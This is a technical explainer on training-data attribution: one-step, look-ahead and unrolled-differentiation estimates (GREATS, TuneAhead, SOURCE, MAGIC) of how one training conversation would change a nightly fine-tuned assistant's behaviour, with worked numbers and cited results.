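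This scaling can reverse a forecast. If a second candidate has a gradient of (1, 4), and the probe gradient is still (−2, 1) and the learning rate 0.01, the plain formula predicts that the probe loss will fall by 0.02. If Adam divides the two entries of the candidate's gradient by 0.5 and 4, the gradient becomes (2, 1) and the forecast, ignoring momentum, becomes a rise of 0.03.

Momentum, the running average of gradients, delays the candidate's effect. At the usual setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. If the scaling stays constant, about 10% of the candidate's direct effect on the parameters occurs in the first step and about 65% within ten steps. Most of the parameter change in a one-step trial comes from earlier batches, and comparison with the control removes that part.

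The trial update also needs an exact copy of the optimizer state. If Adam starts with empty averages, its first step moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Candidates with gradients of (3, −1) and (300, −0.001) would then produce almost identical trial updates.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much accuracy an estimate loses by ignoring the optimizer's momentum and scaling. They trained models with AdamW and measured the effect of removing an example from one step of a particular run (trajectory-specific leave-one-out). They compared this effect with two estimates, one that treated the optimizer as plain gradient descent and one that modelled its momentum and scaling. At each model's lowest learning rate, the plain gradient descent estimate had a rank correlation with the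 true effects of 0.480 for GPT-2 and 0.330 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The estimate that modelled momentum and scaling had correlations of 0.842 and 0.665.

Those figures measure effects at the end of a run, which are harder to predict than the effect of one step. Deng and colleagues found that, in small digit classifiers, the corrected estimate ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained. A prediction over so few steps can therefore be accurate if it uses the right optimizer.

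### Scoring every batch during training

*GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the one-step formula to choose data throughout a training run. At each step, it draws a batch, scores every example against a small probe set, and trains on only the highest-scoring half.

Picking the top scores directly could fill the half-batch with near-duplicates, each credited with the same improvement. GREATS therefore chooses one example at a time. After choosing an example c, it lowers the score of every remaining candidate z by:

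η² × g(z)ᵀ H g(c)

H is the Hessian of the probe loss, so the penalty is larger when the two examples would move the model in similar directions that affect the probe loss. Wang and colleagues checked this approximation on GPT-2 by comparing predicted and actual changes in loss after one step. Including the Hessian term substantially improved the correlation.

Computing this term for every pair of examples would be too slow, so the practical version of GREATS replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two training gradients. This simplification probably removes most of the correction. If the dot products are of similar size, the penalty is roughly the original score times the learning rate. At the main experiment's learning rate of 0.00002, the penalty would rarely change which examples the method selects.

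GREATS also avoids storing a separate gradient for each example. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, b. For single inputs, the dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore:

(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, but this calculation needs only vectors of length 4,096. For text, the same idea extends to pairs of tokens. Wang and colleagues put the probe examples in the same batch as the candidates, so one backward pass provides all the vectors. When they trained GPT-2 this way, they processed 71.3 examples per second, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training and 4.2 when they computed each gradient separately.

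The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and tested it on nine subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With five probe examples, GREATS reached an average accuracy of 54.2%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training on the full batches. The accuracy reported for each subject is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 questions per subject. If so, the improvement is 17 more correct answers out of 450, from a single training run. On TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, the score rose from 54.3% to 55.0%. The gain in pretraining was marginal.

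Even two probe examples were enough to lower the loss on MMLU test questions. Wang and colleagues suggest the method may have found training examples that helped the model learn the questions' unusual format. A good forecast for a probe set can therefore reflect the probes' style as much as their subject. If the operator's medicine prompts all ask for short answers, a conversation could score well just because its answers are short.

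Later comparisons found smaller benefits. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GREATS on four tasks, averaging four runs for each result. GREATS scored 54.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 54.2% for full-batch training, and 68.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 68.5%. On the coding task, it did slightly worse than full-batch training with both models.

LOOM, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, scored 56.5% and 70.9%. It favours examples whose gradients agree with those of the rest of the batch after Adam's scaling, and it uses no probe set. This helps avoid mislabelled data, but it doesn't predict how training on a conversation would change the model's advice about medicines.

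In a pretraining comparison, *OPUS* (2026) reports an average score of 39.23 for GREATS and 41.75 for its own method, which accounts for the optimizer. It criticises gradient-only scores because they often don't match the optimizer's updates. Wang and colleagues had acknowledged that GREATS uses plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. *Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that existing methods typically judge examples by usefulness alone. GREATS was designed to avoid that problem, but its simplified correction may be too weak.

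### Effects that one update can miss

A single conversation's effect may be too small to measure by sampling answers. Suppose the control gives bad advice 6% of the time and the other copy 6.1% of the time. The operator would need about 450,000 sampled answers from each copy for that difference to be twice its standard error. Measuring the loss on fixed answers avoids sampling noise, although a lower loss doesn't guarantee better advice.

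Rounding can also hide an effect. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a parameter near 0.1 can change only in steps of about 0.0005. An update of 0.00002 would leave it unchanged, so the operator should keep the trial copies at higher precision. Even then, graphics processors can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. Deng and colleagues found this error relatively small in their experiments, but it also affects the retraining runs they used as ground truth. The operator could repeat the control update several times to see how large a difference can arise by chance.

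Averaging over the probe set can hide a harmful effect even when the set includes the relevant prompts. Suppose four of the 200 prompts concern the two medicines. If the conversation raises the loss on each of those four by 0.05 and lowers it on each of the other 196 by 0.002, the average loss falls and the conversation looks beneficial. The operator can prevent this by computing a separate result for each topic, but still learns nothing about topics that the probe set leaves out.

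Some effects appear only after training on many similar examples. If an assistant always gives its highest-scoring answer, and the correct answer leads by 2 points, training on one conversation that narrows the lead by 0.01 won't change the answer, but training on about 200 such conversations could. Measuring the lead would reveal the small shift, but the operator would still have to predict how the shifts add up. Testing conversations together helps only if the operator knows which ones to combine, since 10,000 conversations form nearly 50 million pairs.

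Delayed effects are even harder to predict from a single trial update. With a probe gradient of (−2, 1), raising the first parameter by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 each reduce the probe loss by 0.02, so the two changes look equally good in a one-step trial. But if the loss on a later task has a gradient of (0, −3), the second change raises that loss by 0.06, while the first has no effect on it.

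*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern across successive stages of training on skills such as mathematics and coding. Selecting examples by their gradients gave a score of 62.4 on the current stage, against 58.2 for random selection. But the model then learned the next stage more slowly, scoring 0.52 on a measure of early progress, against 0.61. It also lost 9.4 points on earlier stages, against 4.8. The study did not test GREATS, and its gradient-based selector used a different rule, so these figures don't show how much GREATS would lose. Training both copies for more steps before measuring them could reveal some of these delayed effects, but it would take more compute and give the copies more time to diverge.

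## How many training steps should a trial run look ahead?

The look-ahead horizon, K, is the number of further training steps between the candidate's own update and the measurement. The one-step trial has a K of 0. To look further ahead, the operator continues training both copies on Monday's other conversations, using the same batches in the same order, and measures them after K steps. Alternatively, the operator can estimate where those steps would lead without running them. (Two things with similar names are unrelated: the Lookahead optimizer, which is a rule for updating parameters, and *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which puts the opening words of each answer into the training prompt to preserve a model's safety training.)

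Running the steps takes a lot of compute. Training on one night's 10,000 conversations in batches of 32 takes about 313 updates. A ten-step look-ahead for every conversation would take 110,000 updates, or about 350 nights of training, even if all the trials shared one control. Looking ahead for only the 50 most suspicious conversations would take 550 updates.

### How a difference shrinks or grows

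Later training can change the size of a candidate's effect a great deal, even in a model with one parameter. Let the loss on the later data be ½h(θ − m)², where h is the curvature and m is a constant. Each step then changes θ by −ηh(θ − m). Subtracting the control's update from the trial copy's removes m, which leaves a simple rule for the gap between the two copies:

new gap = (1 − ηh) × old gap

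If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, and a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps. If the curvature is the same size but negative, each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, and it grows to 2.59. A one-step trial would overstate the ten-step effect nearly threefold in the first case and measure well under half of it in the second.

When the curvature is zero, the gap stays the same, which could easily happen with the disputed conversation. Training on Monday's other conversations will probably undo some of the damage if several of them describe the two medicines correctly, but it may do little to correct the assistant if none of them mentions the medicines.

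With more than one parameter, later training can also reverse the effect. Suppose the candidate moves one parameter by 1 and another by 0.5. The probe loss rises by 1 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the candidate initially raises the probe loss by 0.5. If the first gap then shrinks and the second grows at the rates above, the candidate lowers the probe loss by 0.95 after ten steps.

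Training makes less progress in K steps when the learning rate is lower. In the first example, the gap after ten steps is 0.35 at the original learning rate and 0.60 at half that rate. Adam's momentum is another reason to use a larger K, because it spreads the candidate's own update over many steps.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem in methods that automatically pick the learning rate that gives the lowest loss a few steps later. Lowering the rate quickly reduces the loss by damping random movement in directions where the loss is steep, but it also slows progress in shallow directions, where the benefit arrives much later. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, these methods chose learning rates that were too small by orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues did not test data selection, but a short trial could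 be similarly biased towards conversations whose benefits arrive early.

### Choosing data with a K-step score

Deng and colleagues used an estimated look-ahead to select data during training. At each step, their method draws a batch of candidates and gives each candidate z this score:

score of z = g(p) · d(z, K)

As in the one-step formula, g(p) is the gradient of the probe loss at the current parameters. The second term, d(z, K), estimates the gap K steps later between a model that skipped z and a model that trained on it. A positive score means that skipping z would raise the probe loss, so the method trains on the candidates with the highest scores and drops the others. At K = 0, the score is the one-step score that GREATS uses, without the correction for similar examples. For a larger K, the method carries the gap forward using AdamW's update rule, including its momentum and scaling.

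They tested the method in four settings and chose K for each by its performance on the validation data:

| Model and training data | Validation data | Examples kept per step | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | Other digits | 32 of 64 | 10 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Other digits | 32 of 64 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tulu 3 instructions | 16 TyDi QA questions | 4 of 8 | 2 |
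| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 16 SAMSum dialogues to summarise | 6 of 8 | 2 |

The main comparison was with offline selection, which trains once on all the data, scores each example by its estimated effect at the end of that run, and then retrains from scratch on the best examples. Its horizon is therefore the rest of the run. Online selection with a short horizon matched or beat offline selection in all four settings.

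The size of the advantage varied. Deng and colleagues compared the two methods on Tulu 3 using test perplexity, a measure of prediction error that equals 1 when every prediction is perfect. When both methods kept half the data, perplexity was 1.886 for online selection and 1.957 for offline. When both kept 80%, it was 1.933 and 1.939, a difference well within the variation between runs.

These results are only indirect evidence for a short horizon, because the two methods also differ in when they score examples. Online selection scores each example against the current model, while offline selection uses scores from an earlier run. Deng and colleagues compared the selectors with one another and not with random selection, so the results don't show how much either method helped.

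In a cleaner test, Deng and colleagues changed only K and the learning rate, trying horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps on the fully connected digit network. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the longest horizon they tried, the best value at the lowest rate could be higher. The learning rate fell a hundredfold while the best K rose only fivefold, so the operator can't assume that K scales in inverse proportion to the learning rate. These results come from one tiny network, and the pattern of longer horizons at lower learning rates is more likely to carry over to the assistant than the exact values.

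### Estimating the steps or running them

A longer horizon lets the estimate include more of how later training changes the candidate's effect, but it also accumulates more error. The estimate assumes that the gap responds linearly to each update. Deng and colleagues show that the error this adds at each step grows with the learning rate and roughly with the square of the gap. Lower learning rates therefore add less error per step, which would explain why the best K was larger at those rates.

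A small example shows how quickly the estimate can fail. Let the later loss be ¼(θ² − 1)², which has a peak at θ = 0 and minimums at −1 and 1. The control sits exactly on the peak, where the gradient is zero, and the candidate has moved the other copy to 0.1. The curvature at the peak is −1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the straight-line estimate multiplies the gap by 1.1 at every step. In reality, the copy slows down as it approaches the minimum:

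| Further steps | Estimated gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 11.74 | 1.00 |

The estimate is good at 10 steps, twice the true value at 30, and useless at 50. An online selector also has to score examples using only what it can compute at the current parameters, because the later updates have not happened yet.

Actually running the K steps avoids the straight-line error, because the training code computes each gradient at the copy's current weights. It also lets the operator measure the probe loss directly. A 100-step run includes every shorter horizon, so the operator can measure both copies after 1, 10, 30 and 100 steps with little extra compute beyond the added measurements. If the difference between the copies is still changing quickly at 100 steps, the horizon is too short to show the lasting effect.

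The result still depends on the batches that follow, and two copies can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the candidate's content. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran an experiment much like a look-ahead trial. They copied a network partway through training, made a small change to one copy's parameters, and then trained both copies on identical batches with identical random choices. One type of change was a training step on a randomly drawn batch, rescaled to a chosen size.

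Early in training from scratch, changing a single weight was enough to send two copies of a network to different solutions, as shown by a rise in the loss along the straight line between their parameters. This sensitivity fell rapidly as training continued, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training made some language models less stable.

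The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training. Schioppa and colleagues had found that such distances grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, though the growth slowed later. The operator should therefore measure the drift in the assistant rather than assume a rate.

The nightly update starts from a trained checkpoint, so a real look-ahead should be more dependable than it would be in a new network. But training on any conversation slightly changes the parameters. To measure the effect of such a change alone, the operator can run the same look-ahead with several harmless conversations in place of the disputed one. If they change the medicine answers about as much as the disputed conversation does, the trial gives no reason to reject that conversation. This comparison also limits K in practice, because unrelated differences have more time to grow in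 a longer run.

### Forecasting a whole fine-tune from a short probe

Some researchers use a short run to forecast the final result of fine-tuning on an entire dataset. Their methods don't score single examples, but they provide some of the best evidence on how well the first steps of a run predict its final result.

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a model's benchmark score from 24 features of a planned run. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how unlikely its text is according to the base model. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run with the planned settings. They include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates, the size of the gradients and how far the parameters move. A set of decision trees fitted to the results of earlier runs turns the features into a forecast.

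The main experiment used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored by accuracy on the MMLU exam questions and averaged over three seeds. All the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of forecasts were within 3 points of the true score. The error rose to 3.50 with the dataset features alone and 3.38 with the probe features alone, so each group contains information that the other lacks. Extending a straight line from the probe's loss gave an error of 7.43.

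The same features also worked for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with a typical error of 2.17 points. Luo and colleagues report similarly strong results for summarising SAMSum dialogues. The typical error on MMLU rose to 3.75 points for a smaller Qwen model and 5.02 for Llama-3-8B, with only 400 to 450 runs for each. They fitted a new predictor for each model, so the results don't show that a predictor fitted to one model works on another.

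Lengthening the probe from 100 to 200 steps made almost no difference to forecast accuracy. The share of forecasts within 2 points of the truth was 32.8% with no probe, 82.5% with 100 steps and 82.8% with 200. The average probe time rose from 7.76 minutes with 100 steps to 12.11 with 200.

Two features of the experiment made forecasting easier. First, the outcomes varied widely. The reported errors and R-squared values imply a standard deviation of about 17 points, so much of the task was to separate good runs from ruined ones. Second, Luo and colleagues built the datasets from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly by sampling, slicing, adding noise and generating variants, and then split the runs at random. A test run could use a variant of data that the predictor had already seen, so errors are likely to be larger for a company with an unfamiliar dataset.

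The predictor can still save compute when a developer has many datasets to try. With a pass mark of 55% on MMLU, it selected 36.1% of the runs for full fine-tuning, including 94.5% of those that would have passed. This saved 58.4% of the compute after accounting for the probes. That figure excludes the earlier runs needed to fit the predictor, which would have taken about 3,900 GPU-hours at the paper's rough estimate of three GPU-hours per run, not counting any repeats with other seeds.

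None of this would help much with the disputed conversation. The operator could run the forecast on Monday's data with and without the conversation, but removing one conversation from 10,000 would barely change the dataset features. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the two forecasts would probably be identical. Any real effect on a broad exam score would also be far smaller than 1.47 points. Luo and colleagues warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter.

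### How much a longer probe can reveal

Three of the same researchers then studied the limits of these forecasts. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, consider the best possible forecast after c steps of a probe and split its expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible part + V(c)

The irreducible part is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the entire training run, for example because the final evaluation is noisy. V(c) is the extra uncertainty from having seen only the first c steps. It can't increase as the probe gets longer, because a forecaster can always ignore the later steps.

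This split classifies some of the randomness of training differently from Ilyas and Engstrom's split. A forecaster who knows only the data has to treat the effect of the shuffle as irreducible, but a probe reveals part of it, provided the full run continues from the probe or repeats its random choices.

Luo, Wang and Tang also derive a limit on how quickly a longer probe can help. For some positive constants A and α, and for large c:

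V(c) is at least about A × c^(−α)

The limit exists because each future batch will add noise to the parameters that nobody can observe yet. In the derivation, the learning rate falls in proportion to c^(−ρ), where ½ < ρ ≤ 1, and α = 2ρ − 1. Halving the remaining uncertainty takes at least about twice as many steps when ρ is 1 (α = 1), and at least about four times as many when ρ is 0.75 (α = 0.5). A developer should therefore stop the probe when the next step's reduction in error wouldn't be worth the compute.

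The derivation assumes that the model has settled near a stable solution, so it doesn't cover sudden changes early in training, when a short probe takes place. It also gives only a minimum for the remaining uncertainty, which a particular probe may not reach.

They sort fine-tuning tasks into three regimes according to what limits the forecast:

| Regime | What limits the forecast | Examples |
|---|---|---|
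| Static-sufficient | Very little after the first few steps, since the data and model largely settle the result | Classifying film reviews as positive or negative |
| Dynamic-critical | Information that emerges slowly during training | Arithmetic word problems, complex code |
| Noise-dominant | A large irreducible part | Data with many wrong or ambiguous labels |

To test the theory, Luo, Wang and Tang ran each task 1,500 times at each probe length and fitted a curve to the variation between runs. A 25-step probe put 69% of tasks in the same regime as the full analysis did. This rose to 90% at 100 steps and stayed there at 200 steps, which took 1.71 times as much compute as 100.

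The experiments support the theory less strongly than one might expect from the number of runs. The researchers adjusted the measured uncertainty so that it could never rise with a longer probe, so part of the predicted decline comes from the adjustment. They also assigned the regimes after fitting the curves, so the clear separation between regimes is partly due to how the regimes were defined. Agreement with the full analysis shows that the classification is stable, but not that the forecasts are accurate.

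Both papers found little benefit in going beyond about 100 steps. They share three authors, a type of fine-tuning, and several models and benchmarks, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. TuneAhead uses 100 steps only as a default setting, and Luo and colleagues note that the best length could differ for full fine-tuning or larger models.

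## What does differentiating through the whole training run add?

Unrolled differentiation applies the chain rule through every step of a training run to find how one example's weight affects the final output. The K-step score covers only a few steps from the current parameters, while unrolling covers the whole run. Unrolling uses the model's actual gradients and curvature at each step, so the calculation can't start until the run has finished, and forecasting an example's effect this way requires a trial run first.

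### From one step to the whole run

Suppose the disputed conversation, z, joins the batch at step k with weight w:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(k) × (batch gradient + w × g(z))

Raising w above 0 opens a gap between this run and the run without z. Per unit of weight, the gap right after the step is −η(k) g(z). Every later step multiplies the gap by a curvature factor, as in the one-parameter look-ahead:

new gap = (I − η(t)H(t)) × old gap

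H(t) is the Hessian of the batch loss at step t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the run has T steps, a dot product with the probe gradient at the end turns the final gap into a change in the output:

change in output ≈ −η(k) × g(p)ᵀ [I − η(T−1)H(T−1)] … [I − η(k+1)H(k+1)] g(z)

If z is in the last batch, the formula has no curvature factors and reduces to the one-step dot product. Otherwise, z's position can matter a lot. Suppose the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 in the direction that the conversation pushes the model. Over a night of 313 updates, the effect of a conversation in the first batch shrinks to about 4% of its initial size, while the same conversation in the last batch would keep its full effect.

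The operator can work forwards through this product from the candidate's gradient to get the shift in every parameter, which predicts that candidate's effect on any behaviour. Alternatively, the operator can work backwards from the probe gradient to get one vector for each step. The dot product of a step's vector with an example's gradient gives that example's effect on the chosen behaviour, so a single backward pass through the product can score every example.

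### Treating part of a run as uniform

Exact unrolling requires storing the parameters from every training step, which takes a lot of space. When Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE in 2024, they knew of no exact unrolling of a model with more than 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. It estimates both from saved checkpoints, usually six across three segments.

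It also averages over the steps at which the example might appear. In a direction with curvature h, a segment of n steps then multiplies the example's gradient by a simple factor, apart from a constant that depends on the size of the dataset:

(1 − e^(−ηnh)) / h

When the curvature is high, this is close to 1/h, the factor in the ordinary influence function. As the curvature approaches zero, it approaches ηn. The forecast therefore stays finite even when no other example constrains the model, where the influence function's forecast would be infinite, because a run of limited length can move the parameters only a limited distance. The factor also behaves much like 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηn), so SOURCE provides a reason for choosing this value as the damping constant. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the constant would be 0.1.

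Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models of up to 120 million parameters. Using checkpoints from a single training run, it achieved a higher LDS than the methods they compared it with, including influence functions and TRAK. It also did well when they stopped training early, and when they trained a model on one dataset and then another and estimated the first dataset's effect on the final model. The second case resembles an assistant that trains on new conversations every night. However, every method's correlations dropped sharply when the researchers removed only one example, which is the case the operator cares about.

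The operator could use SOURCE without fixing the order of Monday's data, because the method doesn't need the conversation's exact position. It does require checkpoints from a run on that data. Checkpoints from Sunday night might be an adequate substitute, but Bae and colleagues did not test this.

### Walking the run backwards

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that computes the product exactly. REPLAY saves a few states during training, then returns to the last one and reruns the steps after it to recover the states it didn't save. It carries the probe gradient back through the recovered states, deletes them, and moves to the previous stretch. The reruns have to reproduce the original states, so every random choice must stay fixed.

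A two-billion-parameter model trained with Adam has a state of about 24 gigabytes, with four bytes for each parameter and each of its two running averages. Saving the state at every one of the night's 313 updates would take about 7.5 terabytes. If REPLAY divided the run into 18 stretches, it would need about 36 saved states and three runs' worth of training steps, plus the backward calculations. Repeatedly halving the run instead would reduce the number of saved states to about 17 but increase the training steps to about nine runs' worth.

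MAGIC uses REPLAY to compute the slope of one output with respect to every example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random groups of examples, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of the data, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions and tested on MMLU questions, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, so the operator could compare them with a fixed threshold.

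Part of the gap arises because the earlier methods estimate the average effect over many possible runs, while this test measured the effect in one particular run.

MAGIC's predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, exact metagradients for a ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, the corresponding scores were 0.995 and 0.996.

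These groups are all random, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. A high score for them is weaker evidence about a single conversation, or about a group of conversations that all repeat the same false claim. Gunn (2026) notes in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that random removals may not represent removing many closely related examples.

### When the slope is no guide

MAGIC only works if training is smooth, meaning that the slope changes little when the data weights change slightly. In a smooth run, raising a conversation's weight by 0.02 has about twice the effect of raising it by 0.01. If the run isn't smooth, the exact slope may correctly predict the effect of a tiny change but be useless for predicting the effect of raising the weight from 0 to 1.

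Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth and can produce infinite metagradients. To check a training procedure, they run it three times, first with the chosen inputs unchanged, then with them shifted by a small amount, and then by twice that amount. If the second increase moves the parameters mostly in the same direction as the first, the procedure is fairly smooth. They made ResNet-9's training smoother by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output, which slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand could be enough to make training smooth. The nightly assistant has an advantage here because it starts from a trained checkpoint.

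The method can still fail on a very long run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as they computed it backwards through a run of 30,518 steps. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of more than 10^59 over the whole run, and the usual 32-bit format can't hold numbers much above 10^38. Nearly 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the metagradient's size fixed the overflow, but the forecasts were still poor, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained models for each seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

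Differentiating through shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues did this for four separate 100-step windows in the larger model's training, and the median LDS was at least 0.99 in three windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. A plain dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining tests. This is some of the clearest evidence that differentiating through the later steps adds information.

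The operator's night of training takes 313 steps, which is longer than those windows. In the smaller model, a 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08, and a window with batches of 64 had an LDS of 0.08. Batch size and number of steps varied together in these tests, so it's unclear which was responsible for the low scores. The assistant trains with batches of 32, which is another reason to check the forecasts against a few real retrainings. But it starts from an already trained model, which makes it more like Gemma-2B, where the method worked well.

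### Single examples under AdamW

AdamW-influence, the optimizer-aware estimate that Deng and colleagues tested on single examples, carries three gaps forward instead of one: the gap in the parameters, the gap in the running average of the gradients and the gap in the running average of their squares. These are its rank correlations with the true effects at three learning rates for each model, alongside those of the plain gradient descent formula:

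| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
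| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling the optimizer helped in every case, but for every model except GPT-2 the forecasts were still poor at the highest learning rates. Even the highest rate for Llama is less than a third of the 0.00002 that the GREATS experiments used to fine-tune a larger Llama model, so the operator might well see correlations below 0.276.

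These results look much worse than MAGIC's, but the tests are quite different. Ilyas and Engstrom used smooth training procedures and removed hundreds of examples at once from the image dataset, so errors on individual images could partly cancel. Deng and colleagues started from a faster version of unrolling that approximates each Hessian using the batch's gradients.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the size of the error for each example without retraining. For the two networks trained on digits, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An operator could use a measure like this to decide which forecasts to check with a real trial, although they did not validate it on language models.

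### A rehearsal with the candidate at weight zero

MAGIC's tests measure the effect of removing an example from the training run. The same mathematics can predict the effect of adding one. The derivation below starts from the unrolled formula, and the removal tests above do not directly check it.

1. Fix the seed, the batches and their order for Monday's run, and choose the step, k, at which the disputed conversation would appear.
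2. Train a copy of Sunday's checkpoint on the other conversations, with the disputed one included at step k with weight 0. This gives exactly the same model as leaving it out.
3. Measure the output on the probe set, then walk backwards from the end of the run to step k.
4. Take the dot product of the vector from that walk with the conversation's gradient at θ(k).

Call the vector a(k). It records how fast the final output would change if the gradient entering step k changed, including the effects of Adam's running averages. The forecast for weight 1 is then:

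output with the conversation ≈ output of the rehearsal + a(k) · g(z)

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.1, and the candidate's gradient at step k is −5. Each of two later steps multiplies the gap between the runs with and without the candidate by 0.8. The forecast is that the candidate will raise the final parameter by 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The forecast is exact here, because training on the candidate raises the parameter by 0.5 at step k and the later steps shrink that gap to 0.32.

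Differentiating through the whole training run removes the ordinary influence function's curvature error, because a conversation that appears only once adds no curvature to the later steps. Errors return if the assistant trains on the conversation several times, if Adam rescales the conversation's gradient, or if a straight line can't describe the later losses or the probe loss.

Engstrom and colleagues use something close to this rehearsal to choose training data from a pool. They run training as usual, but at one chosen step they add every example in the pool with an extra weight of zero. Differentiating with respect to these weights estimates the effect of adding a copy of each example, including examples that aren't in the current training set. They then add or remove copies according to the sign of each estimate. On DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image and text data, their method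 beat the previous best by about as much as that method had beaten random selection. This is good evidence that the signs are useful across a large pool, but it doesn't test the predicted size of any one example's effect.

The forecast depends on the order of the data. An operator who doesn't know where the conversation will appear could average its score over several positions, since the backward walk passes through all of them. They could also choose a late position and differentiate through only the last 100 steps, where Lee and colleagues' results suggest the estimate is more reliable. The conversation might have a larger effect at a late position, because less training follows to undo it.

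The score also depends on the seed. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. If the real run shuffles the data differently from the rehearsal, the score for one conversation could be worthless. Averaging over several rehearsals would predict the average effect, but would take several times the compute.

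Later data are less of a problem if the operator only wants to forecast Tuesday morning's assistant, because Monday's other conversations already exist by Monday evening. A forecast for Friday would need conversations that users haven't written yet. Even if the operator guessed them, the rehearsal would hold them fixed, so it would forecast replay rather than recollection.

The operator can't put every conversation at weight 0, because that would leave nothing to train on. The method therefore suits a short list of suspicious conversations held back from an otherwise acceptable night's data. Each score is for adding one conversation alone, so their sum could be wrong if the conversations reinforce one another. If another suspicious conversation turns up later that evening, the operator can score it with one gradient and one dot product, provided they saved a(k) and θ(k).

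### Many candidates or many behaviours

In practice, MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model once, for each output it measures. A trial run with a candidate takes one training run, plus a control that all the trials can share. But it produces a real model, so the operator can test it on as many behaviours as they like. In nights of training, the comparison looks like this:

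| Held-back conversations | Behaviours to forecast separately | Backward walks | Full trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3–5 | 51 |
| 50 | 20 | 60–100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3–5 | 1,001 |

A single trial update takes far less compute than a full trial run, but like a full run it tests only one candidate at a time, on every behaviour. A backward walk scores all the candidates at once, but only on one behaviour. The operator could average all 200 probe prompts into one output and do a single walk, but a separate walk for the four prompts about medicines would be safer.

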